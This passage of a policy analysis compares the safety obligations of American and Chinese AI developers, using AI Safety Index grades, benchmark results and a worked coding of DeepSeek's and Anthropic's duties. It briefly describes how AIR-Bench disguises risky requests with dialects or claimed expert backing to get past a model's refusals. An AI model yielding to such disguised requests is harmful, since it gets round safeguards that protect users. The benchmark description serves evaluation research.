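| Reviewers | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Latest evidence | 24 June 2025 | 8 November 2025 | 3 June 2026 |
| Allowance for state rules | A caveat beside the results | Summaries of Chinese rules for reviewers; references to the EU's code of practice | The same, plus laws from California, New York and Illinois |

The index's domain on current harms relies heavily on outside tests of how models behave, so the index as a whole does not rest only on company documents. But its domain on safety frameworks assesses only frameworks that companies have published, and its domains on information sharing and governance also depend largely on what companies make public.

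A single document can therefore change a company's rank. In the winter 2025 edition, DeepSeek's six domain scores averaged 1.02, which put it seventh out of eight. Its score for safety frameworks was 0.55, compared with 1.62 for Meta. If DeepSeek had published a framework as good as Meta's and all its other scores had stayed the same, its average would have been:

(1.00 + 1.67 + 1.62 + 0.00 + 1.14 + 1.74) ÷ 6 ≈ 1.20

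That would have moved DeepSeek up to fourth, ahead of xAI, Z.ai and Meta, even with no change in how it tested its models. The five lowest companies were so close together that small differences in paperwork could reorder them.

### The grades of the Chinese developers

| | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai, overall | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| DeepSeek, overall | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
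| Alibaba Cloud, overall | Not included | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| Z.ai, safety frameworks | F | D- | D- |
| DeepSeek, safety frameworks | F | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud, safety frameworks | Not included | F | D- |

Anthropic came first in the index each time, but with only a C+. No Chinese company ever got more than a D overall or a D- for safety frameworks, as one would expect when none of them had published a framework.

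### Three attempts to allow for state rules

In the summer 2025 edition of its index, the Future of Life Institute gave Zhipu (now Z.ai) and DeepSeek failing grades. It cautioned that the index scored companies on norms such as self-governance and information sharing, which were much less prominent in Chinese corporate culture. Companies in China also relied less on self-governance because the country already had AI regulations, while the United States and the United Kingdom had no comparable rules on frontier AI.

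The caveat was fair, but it didn't change the grades, and readers who looked only at the grades would have missed it. It also applied less to Zhipu than to the other company. Zhipu had promised at the Seoul summit to publish a framework, so its country's corporate culture is not an excuse for not having one. The institute urged Zhipu to keep that promise.

For the winter 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute gave reviewers a summary of the relevant Chinese laws, standards, drafts and guidance in each domain. It wanted them to judge Chinese companies within their own regulatory system, instead of assuming every company would govern itself in public as American and British ones do. It also added two reviewers, including Yi Zeng, dean of a Beijing institute for AI safety and governance.

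The scores of the Chinese companies Z.ai and DeepSeek rose by 0.50 and 0.65 points, while no American company's score rose by more than 0.32. (Google DeepMind is based in London but counts as American here because Google owns it.) DeepSeek improved most in information sharing, where its grade went from an F to a C-. In that category, reviewers noted that Chinese law requires companies to report incidents, and they praised DeepSeek's work on national safety standards. Its grade for safety frameworks remained an F.

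That pattern makes sense if the summaries influenced the reviewers. Reviewers can count a legal duty to report incidents as information sharing, but they can't treat a state rule as a framework that DeepSeek has published. However, the institute had also changed the panel and added three indicators on information sharing, so the summaries may not have caused the whole increase.

In the summer 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute kept the Chinese summaries and placed provisions of American state laws beside the relevant indicators. For example, reviewers grading tests for dangerous capabilities could read that SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. The institute presented all these rules as context and let reviewers decide how much weight to give them. It keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much credit,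 if any, a reviewer gave for obeying a law.

### When a rule stands in for evidence

Taking account of state rules can lead to the opposite mistake. On watermarking, the summer 2026 edition gives DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba a "yes", citing a national standard that requires companies to label AI-generated content and the government's enforcement of it. The institute looked for a watermarking system at each American company. The Chinese companies may well label everything they should, but the rule doesn't prove that they do.

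The same edition describes an apparent breach of Chinese law, which forbids providers to collect unnecessary personal information. In 2025 a Chinese cybersecurity centre found that Z.ai's Qingyan app had collected more personal information than its users had authorised.

Industry commitments can cause similar problems. The evidence on safety frameworks lists all three Chinese companies as signatories of the July 2025 version of the AIIA commitments, but the good evidence that they signed is for the December 2024 version. This probably made little difference to the grades, because companies without a framework received only a small increase for signing such commitments. One reviewer dismissed the commitments as "generic".

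### From praise to "complete passivity"

In winter 2025 the Future of Life Institute reported that reviewers had commended several practices that Chinese rules required or encouraged, including content labelling, incident reporting and structured risk management. The institute concluded that, on some indicators, these rules gave Chinese companies "stronger baseline accountability" than Western companies.

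Seven months later, the summer 2026 edition was much harsher. It called total reliance on government guidance "complete passivity", and attributed the three Chinese companies' ratings largely to their regulatory environment "rather than independent safety leadership".

The two judgments are compatible because they concern different dangers. The winter praise was for labelling and reporting, which Chinese rules cover in detail. The charge of passivity was about strategies for highly advanced AI, on which China has guidance but no binding rules yet. A company can reasonably rely on detailed state rules for its labelling policy, but it has less excuse for leaving loss of control to the regulator when no such rules exist.

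The remark about leadership is harder to defend because it mixes how safe a company's conduct is with whether the company deserves the credit. A safeguard that works protects the public equally whether the company chose it or a ministry imposed it. American frameworks also partly reflect regulation now, because of SB 53, but the institute did not add a similar remark to the American companies' ratings.

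The fall in the Chinese scores also had causes unrelated to regulation. In winter 2025, reviewers praised Z.ai for having outsiders test its model before wide internal use and for letting them publish their results freely. In the 2026 survey, Z.ai said it had commissioned no independent testing of its latest model before release, and its grade for risk assessment fell from D+ to F. The panel had also changed again, and the institute had added indicators on serious incidents and military use.

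### Does regulation replace company commitments?

The institute suggests in both of its later editions that Chinese companies make few voluntary commitments partly because of what their regulators expect of them. This is plausible, because Lantern's developer gains little by writing a public policy on which answers a chatbot may give if the CAC already decides that.

If state rules replace company documents, the gaps in those documents should fall where state rules are strong, and companies should have more reason to write their own policies on dangers the state has not regulated. Comparing content safety with catastrophic risk is a good way to test this, because Chinese rules are strong on the first and weak on the second.

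The summer 2026 edition includes results from two useful tests of model behaviour. The content-safety part of AIR-Bench, a set of 5,694 prompts that researchers based on government regulations and company policies, measures how often a model appropriately refuses. The other test uses expert-level virology questions that specialists judged too hazardous to answer. Lower scores are better here, and a score of 100 appears to mean that the model refused none of the questions.

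| Company | Grade for safety frameworks | Content safety (higher is better) | Hazardous virology (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | 0.85 | 42.3 |
| OpenAI | C+ | 0.87 | 84.0 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 0.83 | 99.5 |
| xAI | D | 0.70 | 43.9 |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.92 | 98.4 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.82 | 99.5 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.80 | 100.0 |
| Mistral | F | 0.42 | 100.0 |

Meta had a C- for its framework but no results on either test.

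#### Content safety

The company document closest to China's content rules is a behaviour specification, which explains how a developer wants its models to respond. None of the three Chinese companies had published one, but nor had Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI or Mistral, and no government had written comparable content rules for those four. The lack of Chinese specifications is therefore weak evidence that Chinese regulation leads companies not to publish them.

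The test results fit the explanation better. The three Chinese companies averaged 0.85 on content safety, slightly above the 0.81 average of the four American companies with results. Something other than public documents seems to be keeping the Chinese companies' models from producing bad content, and a filing procedure that tests for it is an obvious candidate.

But on a second benchmark, Stanford's HELM Safety, Alibaba had the best score, 0.98, while Z.ai and DeepSeek had 0.81 and 0.80, below every American company with a result. All three have to meet the same Chinese rules, so differences between the companies must matter as well. Neither benchmark measures how well a model follows Chinese political restrictions, and the three might be much more alike in that respect.

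#### Catastrophic risk

The prediction fails on catastrophic risk, at least up to June 2026. The state had left most of this subject unregulated, and the three Chinese companies had not filled the gap. None had a framework for these risks or a public programme that paid outsiders for finding dangerous model behaviour. None had published an assessment of whether its flagship model could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Z.ai reported a score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities, but presented it as a measure of ability, not risk.

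They had also published little research on the subject. The institute counted papers and other technical work since 2023 that were relevant to extreme risks. It found four from Alibaba and none from DeepSeek or Z.ai, compared with 46 from Anthropic, 40 from Google DeepMind and 28 from OpenAI.

The three Chinese models refused hardly any of the hazardous virology questions, so their behaviour doesn't suggest a hidden safeguard either. If state rules had served in place of a company framework for this risk, as they may for content safety, the models should have refused many more.

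The American results, though, are a reason not to trust documents too much. Google DeepMind had one of the better frameworks, but its model did as badly on virology as Alibaba's. xAI had the weakest framework of the five American companies, but its model did almost as well as Anthropic's. Part of the reason may be that a framework requires extra safeguards only above its thresholds. Google had judged that its model was below the threshold for biological and chemical weapons.

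#### A looser version of the explanation

A defender of the explanation could say that regulation affects companies' habits, so companies used to waiting for instructions may also wait on subjects where they have received none. The charge of "complete passivity" roughly describes this attitude, and it fits the missing frameworks.

However, this version is hard to test, because it can explain silence on any subject. If companies have only learned to wait for regulation, nobody is managing the risks that the state hasn't regulated yet, so the gaps in Chinese documents aren't harmless, as they would be if regulation had really replaced company commitments. DeepSeek's risk policy of December 2026 suggests that not every company waits, since no binding Chinese rule required it.

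### Mistral and the American deadlines

China's filing procedure has never applied to the European business of Mistral, a French company, but Mistral's published record looks much like DeepSeek's. In the summer 2026 edition, Mistral had no framework, didn't answer the survey and came last with an overall score of 0.33. Like Z.ai, it had promised at Seoul to publish a framework.

The EU regulates AI more heavily than the United States does, but this can't explain why Mistral has no framework, because EU law pushes developers of the most advanced models towards writing one. Mistral therefore doesn't support the idea that regulated companies publish less. The AI Office also started enforcing the relevant duties only on 2 August 2026, two months after the institute stopped collecting evidence, and those duties may not cover Mistral's models if the models aren't advanced enough.

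A simpler explanation is that Mistral's leaders don't take the danger very seriously. Reviewers found them the most dismissive of frontier risk among the leaders of the nine companies. Whatever the cause, Mistral shows that a developer can publish almost nothing about catastrophic risk for reasons unrelated to Chinese regulation.

In the United States, law seems to have had the reverse effect, leading companies to publish more documents. The institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. The clearest case is Anthropic, which wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53.

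The dates support this only in part. Meta and Google DeepMind updated their frameworks in April 2026, after California's law took effect but before EU enforcement began and before the New York and Illinois laws apply. The institute assessed versions of OpenAI's and xAI's frameworks from April and August 2025, before California passed SB 53. Most of the five companies had frameworks long before any law required one, so the law may explain some revisions but not the original decision to publish.

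If law has opposite effects in the two countries, it is probably because California requires a public document and China requires a confidential submission. An analyst who treats "regulated" as a single category will miss this difference.

More documents don't necessarily mean more safety. In the new version of its framework, Meta dropped its promise to stop development when a model reached the "Critical" threshold and promised instead to develop the model with mitigations. Google's first framework said the company "would" pause development or deployment in some circumstances, the second said only that it might, and the third left this out. Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause in the same period.

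Between winter 2025 and summer 2026, Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B-, and Meta's rose from D+ to C-. Reviewers objected to the weaker promises, and one judged that Anthropic's retreat had undermined frameworks across the industry. But the newer documents also contained more detail about thresholds, threat models and outside review, and the reviewers evidently gave that more weight. Google's grade fell from C+ to C.

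### Other reasons for publishing little

A developer whose models are behind the frontier has less danger to write about. This may partly explain why DeepSeek has not published a safety framework. It had no model among the ten most capable when the institute chose companies for the 2026 edition, though the institute kept it in because it was still investing in very advanced AI. But Meta was in the same position in the winter of 2025 and had already published a framework. A framework is also most useful if the company writes it before its models become dangerous, so being slightly behind is a poor reason for not having one.

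A company may publish less about safety because it has fewer safety staff, since it needs specialists to write a framework and more of them to carry it out. In the 2026 survey, Z.ai described a safety centre with at least ten technical staff working on immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). OpenAI listed eight safety teams and projects, including ones on dangerous capabilities and scheming. This difference could well explain why Z.ai has published so little on catastrophic risk. It can't explain Alibaba's record, because Alibaba can afford to hire as many specialists as it wants.

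**Open weights.** Most frameworks rely partly on filters, account bans and monitoring, so a company that releases its model's weights may struggle to write a framework it can follow. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral all released the weights of their flagship models, and none had a framework. But Alibaba kept its flagship's weights private and also had no framework, and Meta published a framework while it was still releasing the weights of its best models.

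Some companies may do more than they publish. The institute found no public plan from Z.ai for monitoring the models it uses internally. In the survey, however, Z.ai reported that it logs all internal use for at least 30 days, checks the logs for abnormal activity and watches for suspicious outputs as they appear. It also reported a written policy of telling regulators if tests show that a model exceeds the company's limit for unacceptable risk, even if it never releases the model. OpenAI reported having no such policy.

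Z.ai added that it has an internal plan for keeping very advanced AI under control, but hasn't published it because the field is changing fast and many solutions are uncertain. The Future of Life Institute can't verify these answers and has to assume that companies respond truthfully. Still, the answers show that a lack of published information can mislead, since without the survey Z.ai would have looked the same as a company with no internal monitoring.

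DeepSeek and Alibaba answered neither the winter 2025 survey nor the 2026 one, so outsiders can't tell whether they have similar practices. Two companies outside China, Mistral and xAI, also didn't answer in 2026. Meta didn't answer in 2025 but did in 2026, when it rose from sixth place to fourth. Its new framework and further testing also contributed to the rise.

### What nine companies cannot show

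In June 2026, all five American companies in the index had a framework, and none of the other four companies did. Because having a framework lines up exactly with being American, it is almost impossible to tell which feature of the country matters. American companies share a legal system, but they also compete for the same safety researchers, answer to the same journalists and copy one another's documents. Any of these could have produced the pattern.

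The other possible causes also overlap. All five companies with a framework kept their flagship models' weights private, while three of the four without one released theirs. The companies that produced the most safety research also had the best frameworks, so it is unclear whether research staff produce the frameworks or whether leaders who care about the risk are behind both the research and the frameworks. Nine companies are too few to separate this many causes statistically.

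The three editions don't provide a reliable before-and-after comparison either, because China's binding rules on catastrophic risk hardly changed between them, while the panel, the indicators and the models all changed. Within a year, DeepSeek's score nearly tripled and then fell by more than half, though the company had no framework at any point.

European enforcement may provide better evidence. Since August 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce the EU's duties against Chinese developers that offer advanced models in Europe, just as it can against Mistral or OpenAI, while China's own rules have changed little. If Alibaba and Z.ai now publish frameworks for European regulators, their earlier silence was probably due in large part to the lack of an enforced duty to write one. If they submit the documents in confidence, caution about disclosure will look like a more important reason.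 If they write nothing even when regulators can enforce a clear duty, it will be hard to keep attributing their silence to the Chinese regulatory system.

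## How should an analyst map obligations across the three levels?

Nine companies are too few to explain why some developers publish so little about safety, but an analyst can still work out what each developer has to do. The method is to choose a few duties, look for them in state rules, alliance commitments and company documents, and record the results in the same way for both countries:

1. Define each duty by its content before opening any documents.
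2. Search all three levels in both countries.
3. Record the same details for every duty found.
4. If a search finds nothing, record why.
5. Have a second person code the same documents independently.
6. Count the duties in more than one way.

### Defining the duties

An analyst who knows one country's documents can easily look for the same kind of document in the other. For example, an analyst who starts with Anthropic's policy may search Chinese rules for capability thresholds and find hardly any, while one who starts with GB/T 45654-2025 may search California law for a keyword library and conclude that California doesn't regulate AI safety.

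A definition should therefore name an act and a risk, without mentioning a country, a level or a type of document. These five will serve for an example:

- **Content testing:** before launch, measure how often the model produces content that the law prohibits.
- **Capability testing:** before release, test whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack.
- **Stopping release:** withhold a model if its catastrophic risk is above a stated limit.
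- **Incident reporting:** tell a government body about safety incidents involving the company's models.
- **Publishing results:** publish at least a summary of the safety test results for each new model.

"Safety testing" alone would be too broad a category. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) describes an early safety benchmark from CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, that included hazardous chemicals. CAICT classed these as illegal content, along with gambling and pornography. Under these definitions, the chemicals tests count as content testing, because they checked whether a model wrote forbidden text, not whether it made a weapon easier to build than it would be without AI.

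An analyst should not count a general promise as a specific duty. The companies that signed the AIIA commitments agreed to red-team their models, but the text doesn't mention biological weapons or cyberattacks, so the commitments don't require them to test for those capabilities.

### Searching all three levels

| Level | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| State | Laws, departmental rules, standards, TC260 guidance, local regulations | Federal laws and orders, state laws, older laws on unfair business practices |
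| Alliance | AIIA, CnAISDA and Seoul commitments | Seoul commitments, Frontier Model Forum agreements |
| Company | Risk policies, model cards, technical reports, licences, stock exchange filings | The same, plus frameworks that companies write to comply with state law |

An analyst who includes California's law should also check China's local rules, which are easy to overlook. In 2024 Ng counted six provincial-level jurisdictions with policies on large models or artificial general intelligence, including Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong. Most of these policies promote the industry, but they also have provisions on safety testing and ethics.

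Press accounts are useful for finding a document but can differ on what it requires. 刘 reports that DeepSeek must test every model whose weights it plans to release without the online service's filters. 程 lists this test as a condition only for models in the middle tier, L2. Because the two accounts disagree on whether the weaker L1 models need the test, the entry should quote DeepSeek's own 12-page document.

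One document can also create several duties. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), DeepSeek needs one approval to offer a model online and another to release its weights. An analyst should record the two approvals separately because different events trigger them.

ChinaTechNews also reports that the policy refers to red-line categories from version 2.0 of the framework by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI. This reference gives the two organisations no authority over DeepSeek, so any red line the policy adopts belongs at the company level, as a duty DeepSeek chose to take on.

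### What to record

Each entry needs enough detail for another person to check it. These are the entries for capability testing:

| | DeepSeek | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Risk policy | Frontier Compliance Framework, which California's SB 53 requires it to follow |
| Whom it binds | DeepSeek | Anthropic, as a large frontier developer |
| Trigger | Offering a model online or releasing its weights | The points set in the framework, for models trained with more than 10^26 operations |
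| Risk covered | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, manipulation, loss of control | Catastrophic risk, including biological weapons and cyberattacks |
| Legal force | Company promise | Binding through state law |
| Who can see compliance | DeepSeek's ethics committee; the public sees a summary in the model card | State officials and the public see summaries |
| Sanction | Damage to its reputation | Up to $1 million per violation |
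| Date | Published 3 December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 |

The analyst should also note when they last checked the text. Siddiqui and colleagues collected their documents in April 2024, when TC260's technical document on chatbots still mentioned chemical and biological weapons. Before publishing, they had to add that a later draft had dropped the passage.

### Coding rules

An empty cell in a comparison can mean several different things, so the analyst should say which one applies.

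| Code | When to use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No duty found | A search of all three levels found nothing | Anthropic and content testing |
| Duty at another level | One document lacks the duty, but the company has it from elsewhere | Content testing, which DeepSeek's risk policy leaves out but Chinese state rules require |
| Document not public | Outsiders can't read the text or the proof of compliance | The security assessment in a Chinese filing |
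| Practice only | The company has done it but hasn't promised to continue | Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 |
| Draft | The text isn't final | TC260's July 2026 standard on grading AI applications |
| Not yet in force | The law has passed but doesn't apply yet | Illinois's yearly audits, which start in 2028 |
| Withdrawn | The company or government has dropped the duty | Anthropic's pledge to pause |

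The worst mistake is to write "none" for any of the first three, because a reader would then assume that a company with a confidential assessment had done no assessment.

An analyst should treat draft laws with care because some don't come from the government. Ng described two drafts of a Chinese AI law that legal scholars had written, both with provisions on frontier safety. Siddiqui and colleagues included both because the drafts might influence national policy. That was reasonable for their purpose, but neither draft obliges a company to do anything, so a map of obligations should not count them.

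A duty that appears at several levels counts once, with the strongest legal force it has at any of them. Otherwise a company would get extra credit for promising something the law already requires. For the same reason, a company's statement that it will obey the law doesn't need its own entry. But two texts that require "testing" for different risks contain two duties, even if they use the same words.

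Some texts, such as GB/T 45654-2025 and Anthropic's compliance framework, get their legal force from another rule, so the analyst should record them as binding only where that rule applies. For example, the Chinese standard isn't binding for a model that is never offered to the public, and SB 53 doesn't give legal force to a promise about a model below its computing threshold.

Duties from a third jurisdiction need a separate column. According to Zhang and colleagues, for example, the EU's code of practice gives companies two days to report an incident that seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. If DeepSeek reported an incident to Brussels under European rules, that would show it had a duty, but not that China had imposed it. California law could similarly bind a Chinese developer.

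An analyst should apply the same tests to American and Chinese texts. The White House's request for early access to new models is an invitation, and California's November announcement of "mandatory safety standards" is a plan. An American analyst might treat similar texts from Beijing as orders. To check for this bias, the analyst can hide the country names and ask a colleague to code the legal force of each text again.

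### A worked example: DeepSeek and Anthropic

The codes below are an original illustration and do not come from a published study. They cover Chinese and American duties and the international Seoul commitments as of early December 2026.

| Duty | DeepSeek | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Content testing | Binding: Interim Measures | No duty found |
| Capability testing | Company: risk policy | Binding: SB 53, through the company's framework |
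| Stopping release | Company: risk policy | Alliance: Seoul commitments |
| Incident reporting | Binding: Interim Measures, for illegal content | Binding: SB 53, for critical safety incidents |
| Publishing results | Company: a summary in each model card | Binding: SB 53's transparency reports; also the company's own risk reports |

Anthropic tests its models for social harms. Siddiqui and colleagues mention such tests in the technical report on Claude 3, a 2024 model. But that report describes only what Anthropic did with one model, and American law has no equivalent of the Chinese duty to test a chatbot for prohibited content before launch.

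The entry on stopping release is an example of a duty that sits at another level. Anthropic has dropped its own pledge to pause, but it signed the Seoul commitments, which include a promise not to deploy a model that safeguards can't make safe enough. An analyst who reads only Anthropic's current policy would miss this promise.

The next table counts the duties in three ways. It also shows DeepSeek's position on 2 December, the day before it published its policy.

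| Duties counted | DeepSeek, 2 December | DeepSeek, after 3 December | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| In company documents only | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| At any level | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| At a binding level | 2 | 2 | 3 |

On 2 December Anthropic led on all three counts. A day later DeepSeek led on two of them, although its models hadn't changed. Anthropic still led on binding duties because DeepSeek's hadn't changed either.

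An analyst who counted only company policies would have found none of DeepSeek's obligations on 2 December. That count still leaves out content testing and incident reporting, the only two duties the Chinese state enforces. For Anthropic, it leaves out incident reporting and the Seoul promise.

The any-level count corrects this, but it gives a promise that DeepSeek can rewrite next week the same weight as a duty under state law. The binding count has a different problem, because it combines duties about very different dangers. Both of DeepSeek's binding duties concern prohibited content, while all three of Anthropic's concern catastrophic risk. Counting only binding duties about catastrophic risk would give three for Anthropic and none for DeepSeek.

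Small changes in the definitions can also change the counts. If the third duty were to withhold a model that fails any stated safety limit, not just a limit on catastrophic risk, China's filing procedure would qualify, because a chatbot that officials reject can't launch. DeepSeek's binding count would then rise to three, the same as Anthropic's.

Obligations also depend on the model. If Anthropic released a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, none of its three binding duties would clearly apply to that model. A map of companies can therefore mislead readers about a particular product.

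The choice of duties can also change the totals. Adding whistleblower protection and reports on internal use would raise Anthropic's total, while adding complaint procedures and labels on AI-generated content would raise DeepSeek's. With only five duties, a lead of one is too small to show that either company has the stronger obligations, so the individual entries are more informative than the totals.

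### How earlier studies compared rules and policies

The AI Safety Index gave its reviewers notes on state rules but left them to decide how much weight to give them. Two earlier projects coded government and company documents together more systematically, though for other purposes.

#### The taxonomy behind AIR-Bench

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* presents a taxonomy of AI risks drawn from eight government policies from the EU, the United States and China, and sixteen company policies from nine developers. Researchers went through every document line by line and extracted the risks named there. They grouped the resulting 314 specific risks into 45 categories, then into 16 larger groups and finally into four main ones. They didn't use language models for this work because the models might have invented entries.

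This level of detail is useful because broad labels can hide differences. Every company's policy prohibited harassment, for example, but none named more than six of the taxonomy's eleven kinds of harassment.

The taxonomy also allowed a direct comparison of Chinese companies' policies with Chinese law. The policies of DeepSeek and Baidu covered more than 90% of the 20 risk categories in the Interim Measures. The exceptions were the unsafe use of AI in autonomous systems and advice in heavily regulated fields such as medicine.

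But these company policies mostly bind users, because they are terms of service, usage policies and licences that tell people what they may not do with a model. DeepSeek's and Baidu's terms also told users to "bear all risks" of using the services. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* deliberately left out documents such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, to focus on prohibitions that could be compared with those in law. DeepSeek's policies prohibited uses in more of the 45 categories than any other developer's. This doesn't mean that DeepSeek tested for the most risks, and the paper warns against reading coverage as a measure of a company's efforts.

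The researchers separated content from legal force for one jurisdiction, the EU. They found 23 risk categories in its data protection law and AI Act together, but only seven came with mandatory requirements in the AI Act. Counting every risk mentioned would make the EU's rules look more than three times as extensive as its mandatory AI requirements.

They were less careful with China, writing that companies had to reduce each of the 31 risks in TC260's 2024 technical document. The document was not binding by itself, but officials used it to judge filings. The claim was therefore nearly right for public chatbots but wrong for a model that a company kept in-house.

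Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *AIR-Bench 2024*, turned the taxonomy into a test of how models behave. They used language models to write risky requests for each of the 314 risks, and people then revised the requests. Some versions use an uncommon dialect or a claim of expert support, since a model that refuses a plain request may accept a disguised one. One request was for a loan decision based on a bank customer's finances. Most models made the decision without warning against using it for a real customer.

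Another language model, GPT-4o, scored each refusal 1, each unclear answer 0.5 and each helpful answer 0, even if the helpful answer included an ethical warning. The benchmark's main result is the share of answers that scored 1, which ranged from 15% for DBRX Instruct to 89% for Claude 3 Sonnet among the 22 models tested. GPT-4o's grades agreed well with human graders' (0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement).

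These results show how a model behaves, which a map of obligations can't, but they don't show who required it to refuse. A model could refuse because of a Chinese filing, a company policy or a side effect of training, and the score would be the same. A model that refused everything would score 100%. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be desirable and that safety requirements differ between jurisdictions. The benchmark is best used after the mapping, to check whether models behave well on the risks their developers have a duty to control.

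#### Siddiqui and colleagues' comparison of documents

Siddiqui and colleagues wanted to find subjects that the American and Chinese governments could usefully discuss. They collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including laws, standards, company white papers and reports on new models. Researchers fluent in Chinese and English read the originals and extracted 430 passages, each labelled with the risk it discussed, the approach to governing AI, or both. For each subject, they rated the overlap between the two countries as strong, moderate or weak.

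The study found strong overlap on making AI transparent to users and on reliability, and moderate overlap on dangerous capabilities, model evaluations and licensing. Privacy was the only major risk with weak overlap. Coding individual passages was a good choice, because a single law can contain a strict duty in one article and a vague goal in the next.

However, documents can cover the same topics without giving companies similar duties. For example, Siddiqui and colleagues write that both countries have a government requirement on red-teaming. Their American evidence is an executive order directing agencies to set guidelines, and their Chinese evidence is GB/T 42888-2023, a recommended standard. Under the coding rules above, neither text by itself gives a developer a binding duty to red-team a model.

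The study's selection of documents also limits what it can show about current obligations. It covers only national policy, so an update using the same selection criteria would leave out SB 53 and the laws of New York and Illinois. Federal executive documents supplied 161 of the 189 American passages, many of them from President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump later rescinded. The company documents are also uneven, with thirteen from China and three from the United States.

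Two of the researchers independently rated each case of overlap and discussed their disagreements, but the team did not calculate a formal measure of agreement. A map of obligations should include one, at least for ratings of legal force. If two careful people often disagree about whether a text is binding, readers need to know that before they trust the totals.

### Whether companies carry out their duties

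Even a perfect map of texts would not show whether a company meets its obligations. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, which it had never had to act on. Nine months later, it postponed the initial training of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to allow more time for safeguards, as 刘 reports. A map would show a company duty to pause during the period when Anthropic did not pause, and no such duty when it did.

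The opposite can happen too. The Future of Life Institute found that reassuring statements by leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI differed from the companies' commercial behavior and what they sought from lawmakers. It concluded that stated commitments were "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". It therefore grades risk assessment on the tests companies have carried out, not on their promises to test.

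An analyst can add a column for evidence of compliance, but should keep it separate from the duty. Four codes are probably enough: an outsider has confirmed compliance, the company claims it, there is no evidence, or there is evidence of a breach.

For example, an analyst can use the CAC's public list to confirm, without relying on the company, that officials accepted a chatbot's assessment. Incident reports are harder to check because both California and China receive them in confidence. A company with no known reports may have had no incidents or may have hidden them.

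DeepSeek's policy is too new for there to be much evidence of whether the company follows it. Concordia AI published its assessment of V4 Pro before the policy came out, so the assessment is evidence only about the model. The next model card will be the first chance to check compliance. If it lacks items the policy requires, outsiders will have evidence of a breach within a day of the release.

### Should legal force and content go into one score?

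Readers often want a single score, and there is a reasonable case for giving them one. A company choosing a model or an official comparing developers can't study dozens of entries. Without a published score, they may weight the entries themselves without noticing.

A single score can make opposite situations look alike. Suppose an analyst rates each duty from 1 to 3 on its legal force and on how serious a danger it covers, then multiplies the two ratings. China's content testing might get 3 for force and 1 for danger, and DeepSeek's promise to test for biological capability might get 1 for force and 3 for danger. Both would score 3, even though the content duty needs a wider scope and the promise needs someone to enforce it.

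Adding up the duties instead doesn't solve the problem. In the worked example, DeepSeek has two binding duties and three that aren't binding, and Anthropic has three and one. If a binding duty is worth *w* times as much as one that isn't, the scores are:

DeepSeek: 2*w* + 3

Anthropic: 3*w* + 1

The scores are equal when *w* is 2, meaning a binding duty counts twice as much as a promise. DeepSeek scores higher if *w* is lower, and Anthropic if it is higher. An analyst can't determine the right value from the documents, because it depends on how often companies keep promises that nobody enforces.

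Publishing legal force and content in separate columns is therefore better. An analyst who must produce one score should state the weights and show how far they can change before the ranking changes. In this example, readers could then see that the ranking depends almost entirely on how much they trust a company's word.
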